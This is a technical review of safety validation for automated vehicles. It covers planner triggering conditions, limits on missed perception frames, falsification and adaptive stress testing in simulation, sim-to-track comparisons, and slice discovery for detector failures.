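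With the six-second horizon, a stationary queue just beyond that horizon is a triggering condition if there is no free lane to move into. At 130 km/h, the car covers 217 metres in six seconds. It can stop well within that distance on a dry road, but the original ODD also allowed a friction coefficient of 0.15, roughly that of ice. At that friction, the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s² and needs some 440 metres to stop.

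Conrad and Schildbach therefore cap the speed at *v* = 6*a*, where *a* is the available braking in m/s², so that a complete stop fits inside the plan. Driving at 130 km/h requires available braking of 6 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.15, the cap is about 32 km/h.

They derived other conditions from the planner's rules in the same way:

| What the engineers wrote | Situation that defeats it | Proposed change |
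|---|---|---|
| The plan must keep a minimum gap to the car ahead | A faster car cuts in, and no plan satisfies the rule | Relax the gap when the car ahead is faster |
| The collision constraints ignore cars behind in the same lane | A tailgater is close behind when the car brakes hard | Penalise hard braking more, and include the distance behind in the cost |
| The car may pass an obstacle only by a proper lane change | The only way past is between two lanes or on the shoulder | Add a mode that relaxes the lane rule |
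| Tyre forces grow in proportion to slip | The car runs onto ice, oil or standing water | Switch to a more accurate tyre model |
| Other vehicles only drive forwards | The car ahead reverses | Plan an immediate stop |

They also worked backward from the planner's error codes. One code means that no plan satisfies all the constraints. They list events that could cause this, including a wrong-way driver, a wild boar on the road and the start of a speed limit, which a car arriving too fast cannot obey at once. Another code means that the solver found no plan, although one may exist. They know of no specific trigger for this code and attribute it to unpredictable numerical problems, so even a planner with readable rules can fail in ways that engineers cannot trace to a condition on the road.

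Conrad and Schildbach listed 40 triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies, using seven kinds of analysis that ISO 21448 suggests. The entries vary in quality. Those in the table explain how the failure happens. Others, such as an oversized lorry or the end of the motorway, came from brainstorming about motorways, and many of these share one general list of possible consequences. Another entry, dirty lane markings, came from work on a lane-keeping system. Conrad and Schildbach could not tell whether such markings would affect the planner or only other parts of the car, because they assume that the map the planner receives is accurate.

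They did not test any of the 40 conditions, so all remain potential triggering conditions. To test them, they propose simulating extreme values in pairs, such as the lowest friction with the least stiff tyres, because trying every combination would take too many runs.

### What the redesign changed

The redesign adds a backup planner that runs continuously on a separate computer and uses a different solver. It uses the more accurate tyre model and drops the comfort and traffic rules, so it can attempt any manoeuvre that is physically possible. A switching program activates it when the main planner finds no plan. If both planners fail, an emergency planner takes over.

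The main planner also keeps the first 200 milliseconds of its previous plan, which prevents it and the motion controller from overcorrecting each other. The car reacts slightly later, but the solver can take up to 180 milliseconds in difficult cases instead of 30. Conrad and Schildbach also narrowed the ODD by raising the minimum temperature from −20 to +4 °C and requiring a fence to keep out wild animals. Where two lanes merge and the right of way is unclear, the car may wait indefinitely, a problem they left to future research.

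Several of these changes add perception tasks. Seven special driving modes cover situations such as a wrong-way driver or a traffic jam in which cars must clear a path for ambulances, but another module has to recognise the situation first. The car also needs a cautious estimate of road friction for the next six seconds. If a neural network makes these judgements, the changes close a gap in the planning rules but introduce a possible error in the network, which engineers cannot read as they could the rules.

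### How many missed frames a planner can tolerate

Conrad and Schildbach assumed a complete list of objects. Without that assumption, engineers can use a planner's rules to work out which omissions matter. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres

If a pedestrian in the lane first becomes visible at 60 metres, the car has nearly 17 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.83 seconds. At 10 frames a second, the detector can miss the pedestrian in eight frames in a row and the car will still stop about 70 centimetres short of them. If the detector misses nine, the car hits the pedestrian at about 4 m/s.

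The limit depends strongly on speed and braking:

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Time to spare | Tolerable misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 26 m | 2.25 s | 22 |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 43 m | 0.83 s | 8 |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 50 m | 0.50 s | 5 |
| 24 m/s | 6 m/s² | 60 m | 0 s | 0 |

These figures assume that the camera takes a frame at the moment the pedestrian comes into view. If the pedestrian appears just after a frame, the car loses almost a tenth of a second, and the limit in the main example drops to seven. If the tracking code reports an object only after three detections in a row, the detector can miss no more than six frames before the first of those detections.

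### Tracing a collision back to the detector

Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a general method for calculations of this kind. Their error model, STEAM, adds sequences of errors to the causal chain in ISO 21448. Their method, MoSAFE, finds the dangerous sequences by weakest-precondition reasoning, a technique for proving programs correct. The weakest precondition for an output covers every input that leads to it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply the technique to hazardous outputs instead of the correct ones programmers usually consider.

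In their example, an automated speed control approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s. Normally the car brakes at 1 m/s² and stops five metres short after 15 seconds, or 150 time steps of 0.1 seconds. If braking has been too weak, the planner increases it to *v*²/(2(*d* − 5)), where *v* is the speed and *d* the distance to the vehicle, up to a maximum of 8 m/s². The hazardous behaviour is an interruption of braking, during which the car accelerates at 1 m/s² in the model.

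An interruption can be split into pieces in endless ways, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima only have to examine single continuous interruptions. They rely on a theorem that one continuous interruption can always cause a faster impact than several pieces of the same total length. With their values, the shortest interruption that leads to contact lasts 1.97 seconds and begins late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about eight metres from the vehicle.

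| Total interruption | Fastest possible impact |
|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision |
| Up to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s |
| Up to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s |
| Up to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s |
| Longer | 15 m/s |

The next step is to work back through the software. When the tracker reports nothing ahead, the planner does not brake, so every step without a reported object counts as an interruption. The tracker keeps reporting an object until the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. It can therefore hide misses from the planner but never adds any, so fewer than 19 missed frames out of 150 cannot cause a collision. This limit is cautious, because many sequences with more misses are also harmless. Where the rules are too complicated for such reasoning, automated search in simulation can be used instead.

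To check the method, Czarnecki and Kuwajima ran a real driving program, WISE-ADS, in a detailed simulator. They fitted the model to the simulated car, including its reaction time, and deleted detections of the stopped vehicle at the moment the model identified as worst. The model predicted that 16 consecutive misses would be safe, including nine that the tracker would bridge. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collision in 100 runs, 24 caused one in 17 per cent of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The prediction was lower mainly because the simulated car accelerated less than the model assumed.

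The result supports 16 as a safe limit for this approach. It supports 23 less strongly, because a hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. The team also tested only the timing that the model selected.

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on errors in measured position and speed. It starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule for the minimum distance between vehicles. For a car at 130 km/h behind one at 80 km/h, the rule requires 109 metres. If developers accept collisions at a speed difference of up to 50 km/h, the measured position may be wrong by up to 17 metres and the speed by about 10 km/h. These limits are generous because they allow a serious crash.

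Yu and colleagues assume that planning adds negligible risk because planners are mostly deterministic and developers can verify them in simulation. Conrad and Schildbach's list is a reason to doubt this. A deterministic planner with a missing rule fails every time the same situation occurs, and simulation reveals the failure only if it includes that situation.

### An exact limit without a scene

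In the pedestrian example, the calculation gives an exact requirement for the detector but doesn't show which scenes would violate it. Low sun, a dinosaur suit or a bicycle beside the pedestrian could each cause a ninth miss.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that developers can always identify such causes, or need to. A network may miss an object because of its background, or because of noise that nobody can describe. Proving the cause might require a second image that differs only in that feature. They propose dividing the expected conditions into groups, for example by weather and type of vehicle, and measuring the probability of the dangerous sequence in each. Multiplying that probability by how often the car encounters those conditions gives a rate of dangerous sequences.

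Such a rate can support a claim about overall risk, but the average for a group can hide failures in rare scenes. For example, a person in a costume on a clear day would count as a pedestrian in good weather, and the detector may handle nearly all of those well. The rate also gives developers little idea of what to fix.

Testers also have to measure detection over the vehicle's whole approach rather than in single frames. A costume that causes a miss in one frame is still there in the next, so long runs of misses can be far more common than they would be if misses were random. If a detector missed one frame in ten at random, nine misses in a row would have a probability of one in a billion.

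*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which bound perception errors so that engineers can prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. Engineers test whether the real perception software stays within the bounds, because it is too complex for them to prove that it does.

Hand-written code elsewhere in the system can narrow the search. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) considers an emergency brake that uses the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees hold, two of the three estimates are within the error limit, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is. Engineers can prove this with Lean 4, a program that checks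 proofs, and concentrate their tests on the remaining conditions, such as narrow vehicles and snowfall, where a camera error could matter. The proof does not identify which images cause such errors.

### When the planner is learned

A car at 20 m/s needs 43 metres to stop whether its planner is learned or hand-written, so the analysis of the vehicle's motion still applies. Working back from that analysis to the detector is less reliable, because it assumes the planner brakes whenever the detector reports an object in the car's path, and a learned planner may not.

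*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes a crash in a photorealistic simulator. UniAD, an end-to-end driving system, detects a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its learned planner keeps driving and the vehicle hits the car after four seconds. A limit on missed frames cannot prevent this crash, because UniAD detected the car.

Look replaced UniAD's planner with each of sixteen hand-written ones and left its perception network unchanged. The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best hand-written planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the comparison cannot show which part was at fault. The attribution is reasonable but not certain, because the two planners drove differently, so the perception network received different images. Seven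 of the sixteen hand-written planners scored below the learned one.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that their method of reasoning backward through the software does not apply to systems made mainly of neural networks. Even when such a system has separate modules, as in the UniSTPA study, the modules may exchange internal numbers that people cannot interpret, so engineers have no readable quantity on which to set a limit.

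Testers can also measure a planner's limits rather than calculate them from a rule. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports tests of Alpamayo R1, a planner that combines vision, language and action in one model, on 15,968 pairs of a driving clip and an image disturbance. The tests treat each type of scenario separately because a planner might tolerate much more image noise when stopping for a high-contrast object than when edging past a parked vehicle. The measured limits depend on the clips and disturbances tested, so they are less general than calculated ones.

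Researchers have also begun to study the internal workings of learned planners. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports internal features that people can interpret and shows that changing individual features can alter the planned path predictably. This could help an engineer investigate a suspected cause of a dangerous plan, but it does not identify all the inputs that lead to one.

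A more practical option is to keep some hand-written logic. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), developers often confine learned methods to higher-level tasks, such as choosing a manoeuvre, and use conventional methods as a safeguard. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise concludes that practical end-to-end systems will probably need mechanisms that constrain or monitor the learned planner while the car is driving. If a hand-written safeguard brakes for every reported object in the car's path, engineers can again calculate how many missed frames it tolerates. But if the safeguard relies on the same detector as the learned planner, neither will brake for a pedestrian the detector misses.

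## Falsification: searching simulated scenarios for a violated requirement

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the system violates a formally stated requirement. Engineers run the driving software in a simulator many times, varying the scenario. They need the software's outputs but not its rules, so the method also works on a neural network, where they can't continue reasoning backward from a hazard.

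### Turning a requirement into a number

Trying scenarios at random can take too long when failures are rare. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers therefore guide the search with a number that shows how close each run came to failure. For a requirement written in formal logic, this number is usually the requirement's robustness.

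Let *x* be the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the point where a pedestrian steps out. The simulator turns *x* into a run in which *d*(*t*) is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at time *t*. If the requirement is that this distance always exceeds 2 metres, the robustness is

*ρ*(*x*) = min *d*(*t*) − 2

where the minimum is over the whole run. A positive value means the requirement held, and a negative value means it failed. Falsification tries to minimise *ρ* until it finds an *x* with a negative value.

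Take the car from the earlier example of missed frames, which travels at 20 m/s and needs 43.3 metres to stop. In three runs, a pedestrian steps into the lane at different distances ahead and stays there:

| Run | Pedestrian steps out at | Smallest distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 m | 16.7 m | 14.7 |
| B | 47 m | 3.7 m | 1.7 |
| C | 44 m | 0.7 m | −1.3 |

Run C violates the requirement even though the car hits nobody. Runs A and B both pass, so a pass/fail result would not distinguish them, but their robustness values show that B came much closer to failure. The next simulation should therefore have the pedestrian step out nearer to the car.

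This example doesn't need a search, because *ρ* is just the pedestrian's distance minus 45.3. There is no such formula for a complete driving program. The program may brake, creep forward and brake again, and a small change in the pedestrian's timing can change the outcome.

Engineers usually write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for properties of signals over time. The operator "always" takes the lowest value over a period, as in the example, and "eventually" takes the highest. Corso and colleagues warn that when a requirement combines several variables, those with large numerical values can dominate the result, so engineers may have to rescale them.

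### The search loop

A falsification tool repeats four steps. A sampler picks the scenario's parameters, a simulator runs the scenario, a monitor calculates the robustness, and an optimiser uses the results so far to guide the next sample. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit of this kind for systems with learned components. Engineers can describe its scenarios in Scenic, a programming language that lets them, for example, fix a junction's position and vary a pedestrian's delay between 7 and 15 seconds.

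The main search strategies differ in how they use earlier runs:

| Strategy | How it picks the next scenario | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws from the set ranges and ignores earlier results | Needs very many runs when failures are rare |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to earlier results and tries points where a low value is plausible | The model is hard to fit with many parameters |
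| Evolutionary search | Combines the scenarios with the lowest values and changes them at random | Can settle on one type of failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | Learns which sequence of disturbances leads to failure with the highest probability | Needs a model of how probable each disturbance is |

Searching only for the lowest robustness can turn up failures that no driving software could avoid, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that in some domains a search can almost always reach a failure. The method therefore looks for the most probable failure under a model of the surroundings.

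If the disturbances *x*₁, *x*₂, … at successive time steps are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of their probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + …

A reinforcement-learning program receives each term as a reward, along with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The total reward is highest when the program causes a failure through the most probable sequence of events. A failure that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 100 scores higher than one that needs three events with a probability of 1 in 10 each. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

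Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the strategy still tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. They found a wider range of failures after adding knowledge of driving to the reward.

The reward can matter more than the algorithm. *Dynasto* (2026) compares several searches on the same budget and counts only failures that meet its validity criteria. A genetic algorithm that fixed every move in advance beat an older reinforcement learner that could react to the tested car, probably because the learner's reward favoured any failure, valid or not. A learner rewarded for valid failures did better than the older one, and adding an evolutionary search over the starting conditions revealed up to 70 per cent more valid failures.

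A failing scenario is only an example, and developers who estimate residual risk also need a rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. To estimate a rate from a search that favours dangerous scenarios, engineers can weight each failure:

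*P*(failure) ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *N* is the total number of runs, the sum covers the runs that failed, *p* is a scenario's probability on the road, and *q* is its probability in the search. If dense fog was ten times as common in the search as it is on the road, each failure in fog counts as a tenth of a failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes a method to find failures, identify the most probable one and estimate the failure rate together. A search that finds no failures generally does not prove that none exist.

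### What the simulator feeds the driving software

A falsification result can reveal a fault only in software that ran during the search. The simulator can supply any of three inputs:

| Input from the simulator | Software that runs | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect list of objects | Planner | Missing or wrong planning rules |
| A list with injected errors | Planner, often with the tracker | Perception errors that the planner cannot tolerate |
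| Camera images or lidar points | Perception network and planner | Scenes that the network misreads, and their effect on the car |

Perfect object lists are easy to produce, and any failure with them must come from the planner or from an impossible situation. Adding errors to the lists shows how much error the planner can tolerate, as in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's test with deleted detections, but the tester chooses those errors, and the perception network might never make them. Simulated sensor data is the only one of the three inputs that can reveal a fault in learned perception, because the other two bypass the network.

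*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses simpler versions of perception to decide where to test the real network. A simulated car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. A radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that an image classifier has to recognise the vehicle. The requirement is that the car never hits the stationary vehicle.

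They ran the model with a classifier that is always right, and then with one that is always wrong. At some speeds and distances, the car stayed safe with the first but not with the second, so the real classifier's answer could decide whether it crashed. They tested the real classifier only at those speeds and distances.

The space of possible images was still enormous, since a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values. The team reduced it to three numbers: the vehicle's sideways position on a desert road, its distance, and the brightness of the picture. They sampled 1,000 such pictures and found that AlexNet, a general-purpose image classifier, tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road but recognise those in either lane. They then put pictures of this kind into the full simulation:

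| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the vehicle ahead | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Left | 12.41 |

Moving the vehicle sideways was enough to prevent the crash, so its position is a triggering condition that a tester can describe and stage. Some other errors were harmless. For example, a second network, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than five metres away, but the radar covers short distances. The result traces a crash back to a property of an image, but it is weak evidence about production cars because AlexNet was trained on general photographs and every picture used the same kind of background.

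### An aircraft confused by its own shadow

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied VerifAI and Scenic to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller steers. Boeing did not tell the university team in advance which images it had used to train the network.

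The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centre line. Within 10 seconds it had to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then stay there. If *e*(*s*) is its distance from the line at time *s*, the robustness is

*ρ* = max over *t* from 0 to 10 s of [ min over *s* ≥ *t* of (1.5 − *e*(*s*)) ]

The team varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, clouds, rain and time of day. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them, and the harder task was finding what the failing runs had in common.

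Plots of robustness against each parameter showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and near an intersection with another runway, where the markings disappeared. It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. The aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. When the team turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

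To locate the fault, they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failing runs. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so all these failures came from the network. This comparison is useful for cars too, because a crash in a full simulation does not by itself show whether perception or planning caused it.

Retraining removed some of the failures:

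| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network still strayed several metres near the intersection and did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In a separate trial, the team continued training the network from the table's second row. Adding general images raised its success rate to 85 per cent, but adding intersection images lowered it to 73 per cent. Fixing one condition can create or worsen another, so developers have to repeat the whole search after retraining.

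The team also ran a guided search on the same network. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler placed 79 per cent of its starting positions in the problem area near the intersection, between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, without anyone inspecting a plot.

### Simulated rain on recorded lidar data

Testers can also change recorded sensor data instead of rendering a whole scene. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) added simulated rain to 123 lidar recordings of driving in clear weather, each 20 seconds long. Their physical model removed points, shifted them and added reflections from drops. A learned detector, a hand-written tracker and a learned predictor then processed the altered recordings. A failure occurred if the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or if the five most confident predictions of its path all ended more than 15 metres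 from its true position.

Adaptive stress testing chose the rain at each step. The table shows the share of recordings in which it found a failure, compared with a random search that used the same number of iterations:

| Rain per hour | Failures sought | Random search | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm | Tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5–15 mm | Tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
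| 5–15 mm | Prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes per recording and random search took 60, so the comparison slightly favours adaptive stress testing. An adversarial attack that deletes the points a detector relies on most found failures in 69.1 per cent of recordings, but it removed about 8 per cent of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with about 0.04 per cent for adaptive stress testing in heavy rain. Delecki and colleagues consider such targeted losses unlikely in reality.

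The search tried up to 2,000 sequences per recording and kept the most probable one that failed, so these percentages are not the chance of a failure in rain. The recorded car also could not react, so the test does not show what a planner would have done. In one case, rain made a neighbouring car that was driving straight appear to be turning into the test car's lane, which might have caused needless hard braking. Testers cannot reproduce that exact pattern of drops on a track, but they can look for the same error in real rain.

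### From the simulator to the test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) checked whether simulated failures also happen with a real car. The researchers built a virtual copy of a Californian test site and ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program with learned perception. The car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The requirement was that the car's centre stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

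The search varied the pedestrian's starting delay, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the pause. About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests violated the requirement, and the violations had no simple relation to the parameters. The team chose seven of the tests to repeat on the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but were close to failures in the parameter space, and two that had passed and whose neighbours were also safe. The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo and a moving pedestrian dummy.

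| Result in simulation | Smallest simulated distance | Track runs | Track runs that violated the requirement | Smallest distances on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 m |
| Failed | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 m |
| Passed, near failures | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 m |
| Passed, near failures | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 m |
| Passed, near failures | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 m |
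| Passed, safe neighbours | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 m |
| Passed, safe neighbours | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 m |

The car violated the requirement in 5 of the 8 track runs of tests that had failed in simulation, and in 1 of the 15 track runs of tests that had passed. The simulator was therefore a useful guide to which tests to stage, which matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs.

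The evidence is weaker for learned perception. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. They attributed one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one to perception, which failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The perception failure led to the only collision. But they did not diagnose the matching simulations, so the collision does not show that the simulator reproduced the perception error.

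The individual distances also matched poorly. In one test, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in a track run. When the team re-simulated several track runs with the recorded timing, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, and five identical simulations gave five slightly different paths. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

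### Reconstructed and generated scenes

Recent simulators often start from a recorded drive. Neural reconstruction builds a 3D model of the recorded scene and renders it from new positions, so the simulated car can brake or swerve where the original did not. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns recordings into scenarios for the CARLA driving simulator. In a test on one real urban scenario, a camera-based driving model's behavior was closer to its behavior on the road with reconstructed images than with CARLA's own images.

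The images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. *AETHER* (2026) describes blur, floating fragments and holes in these views and uses a second network to repair them. There are no real photographs of the new views, so the repair network trains on deliberately degraded versions of the recorded images. A repaired image may look convincing but still lack the detail that would have caused a detection error on the road.

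World models, which learn how scenes change, can generate entire videos in response to driving actions. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a surrogate, a model that imitates the planner under test, to search for dangerous scenes, then renders them as video. It notes that attacks found on one model only partly transfer to another, so testers have to run each scene on the actual planner. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) combines generated images with hostile traffic to test two end-to-end systems, UniAD and VAD. Both systems scored lower than they did in steady traffic, and VAD caused a collision at an intersection.

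Language models can propose the scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) give one model the requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings. A second model criticises each proposed scenario before the simulator runs it. Depending on the result, the first model writes variations or tries something new. The method then groups the scenarios by score and description to identify possible triggering conditions. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. Their scenarios specify obstacles, waypoints and goals, so this finding is more relevant to navigation than to image recognition.

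Many current tests apply a fixed set of disturbances instead of searching. *When and How Severely* tested Alpamayo R1 by applying the same eight disturbances to every clip: four levels of image noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening. In four of the six driving situations with enough clips, the planner was still within the allowed error at the highest noise level, so its noise limit in those situations is unknown. An adaptive search would have raised the noise further, but a fixed set makes it easier to compare software versions.

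### Requirements and parameters that people chose

A search can find only violations of requirements that someone has written. If the only requirement is to stay 2 metres from pedestrians, the search will miss a car that brakes hard for a road sign on an empty road. It will also miss a car that waits forever at a merge. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) observes that an operational design domain describes where a vehicle may operate but not what it must be able to do there. Developers have to write those requirements separately.

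The choice of parameters limits the search in the same way. If a simulator varies only speed, distance and time of day, no optimiser will generate a test with a pedestrian in a dinosaur suit. Coverage metrics do not reveal this gap because they measure only how well the tests fill the space of chosen parameters.

One reply is that engineers can get what is missing from other methods, by turning an unsafe control action from STPA into a requirement, and a guideword list or a sensor calculation into parameters. Varying the parameters can also produce conditions that nobody listed. For example, the TaxiNet team varied the time of day and cloud cover, and the simulator's lighting produced the shadow. This works only for effects that the simulator models, so a costume can appear only if it is in the simulator's library.

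Once the simulation includes the costume, falsification has an advantage over tests of single images because testers do not first have to decide which label the costume should have. The simulator records where the person is, and the car must not come within 2 metres of a person whatever they wear, so a violation can expose a dangerous gap in the training labels. Testers still need to inspect the labelling rules and data to learn whether the insufficiency is one of specification or performance.

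### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Simulated images may provoke errors that real ones would not. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that many simulators use idealised camera models and add sensor noise of constant strength, unlike real sensors. *Drive&Gen* (2025) also reports continuing concern about the realism of generated sensor data. An optimiser can make the problem worse because it searches for the lowest robustness. If a badly drawn pedestrian is the easiest way to make the detector fail, the search will keep returning to that pedestrian.

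Developers respond by comparing the network's outputs on real and rendered images. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes a planner trained only on real data and tests it on both real and rendered views. Its perception score is lower on the rendered views, but the planner apparently still retains the information needed for planning. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs a scene from a car's front camera, renders the view from the front-left camera, and checks whether a detector finds the same objects in the rendered view as in the real image from that camera.

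These comparisons justify more trust in a simulator on average, but a search deliberately picks unusual scenes, so testers should check each important failure separately, on a track or with real images. They can also repeat it in a different simulator, in line with *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), since two simulators are less likely to share the same rendering error. These checks don't reveal failures that happen on the road but that the search misses because the simulated images are too clean.

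In late 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a common method for judging simulators. It is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. It covers the simulator's performance, its development process, and how testers use it. The scheme can support applications under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. The regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible.

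A qualified simulator can still run an incomplete set of scenarios against an incomplete set of requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a developer that contributed to the document, said he hoped it would be extended to cover the latest simulation methods. Developers who rely on neural reconstruction or generated video may therefore have to supply much of the evidence for these methods' credibility themselves. They can avoid rendering by searching recorded images from real cameras, but these images cannot show how the car would have responded.

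## Searching a trained perception model for groups of inputs it gets wrong

One advantage of recorded images over simulated ones is that an error on a recorded image is an error on a real scene. Developers can run a detector on thousands of labelled images, collect its mistakes and look for what they have in common. They want to find failure slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the model errs far more often than on average. Researchers call this search slice discovery.

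Let *e*(*S*) be the model's error rate on a group *S* and *e*(*D*) its error rate on the whole dataset. The group is a candidate if

*e*(*S*) − *e*(*D*) > *τ*

where developers choose the threshold *τ*. This condition is not enough by itself, because the set of all the model's errors meets it with an error rate of 100 per cent. The members of the group must also share something that a person can put into words, such as "bicycles partly hidden by a person". Otherwise a data team would not know what to collect, and a tester would not know what to stage.

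### From a pile of errors to a described condition

In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) present a slice-discovery tool for object detectors, developed largely at the car supplier Bosch. They trained a car detector on PASCAL, a public set of photographs, and ran it on images not used in training. They counted a detection as correct if its box and the labeller's box overlapped by more than half of their combined area. The detector made 752 correct detections and 186 false ones, and missed 209 cars.

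The tool then converts each error into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image so that similar images get similar lists. An embedding of the whole photograph would combine all the cars in it, so the tool uses a crop of the detection and a wider crop of its surroundings. The wider crop can explain an error, as in one case where the detector mistook three barrels for a car and the surroundings showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

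Next, a clustering algorithm groups errors whose embeddings lie close together and leaves out isolated errors. For the car detector, it found 13 groups. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, describes each error in a group, and a language model condenses the descriptions into one explanation. Finally, developers test the explanation on new images.

Each step depends on an assumption:

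| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Run the model on labelled data | The labels are right, and the data include the condition |
| Embed each input | Inputs that fail for the same reason get similar embeddings |
| Cluster the errors | The reason recurs often enough to form a dense group |
| Describe each group | The feature that someone notices is the one that causes the errors |
| Test on new images | The images match the description and are otherwise typical |

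Six engineers who work on driver assistance and automated driving tried the tool. One group of errors came from airports, where the detector mistook aircraft and trucks for cars. In another group, which was mostly motorcycles, only 12 per cent of the objects reported as cars were cars. An analyst listing difficult conditions for a car detector would be unlikely to include airports, so the search can find conditions that nobody named in advance.

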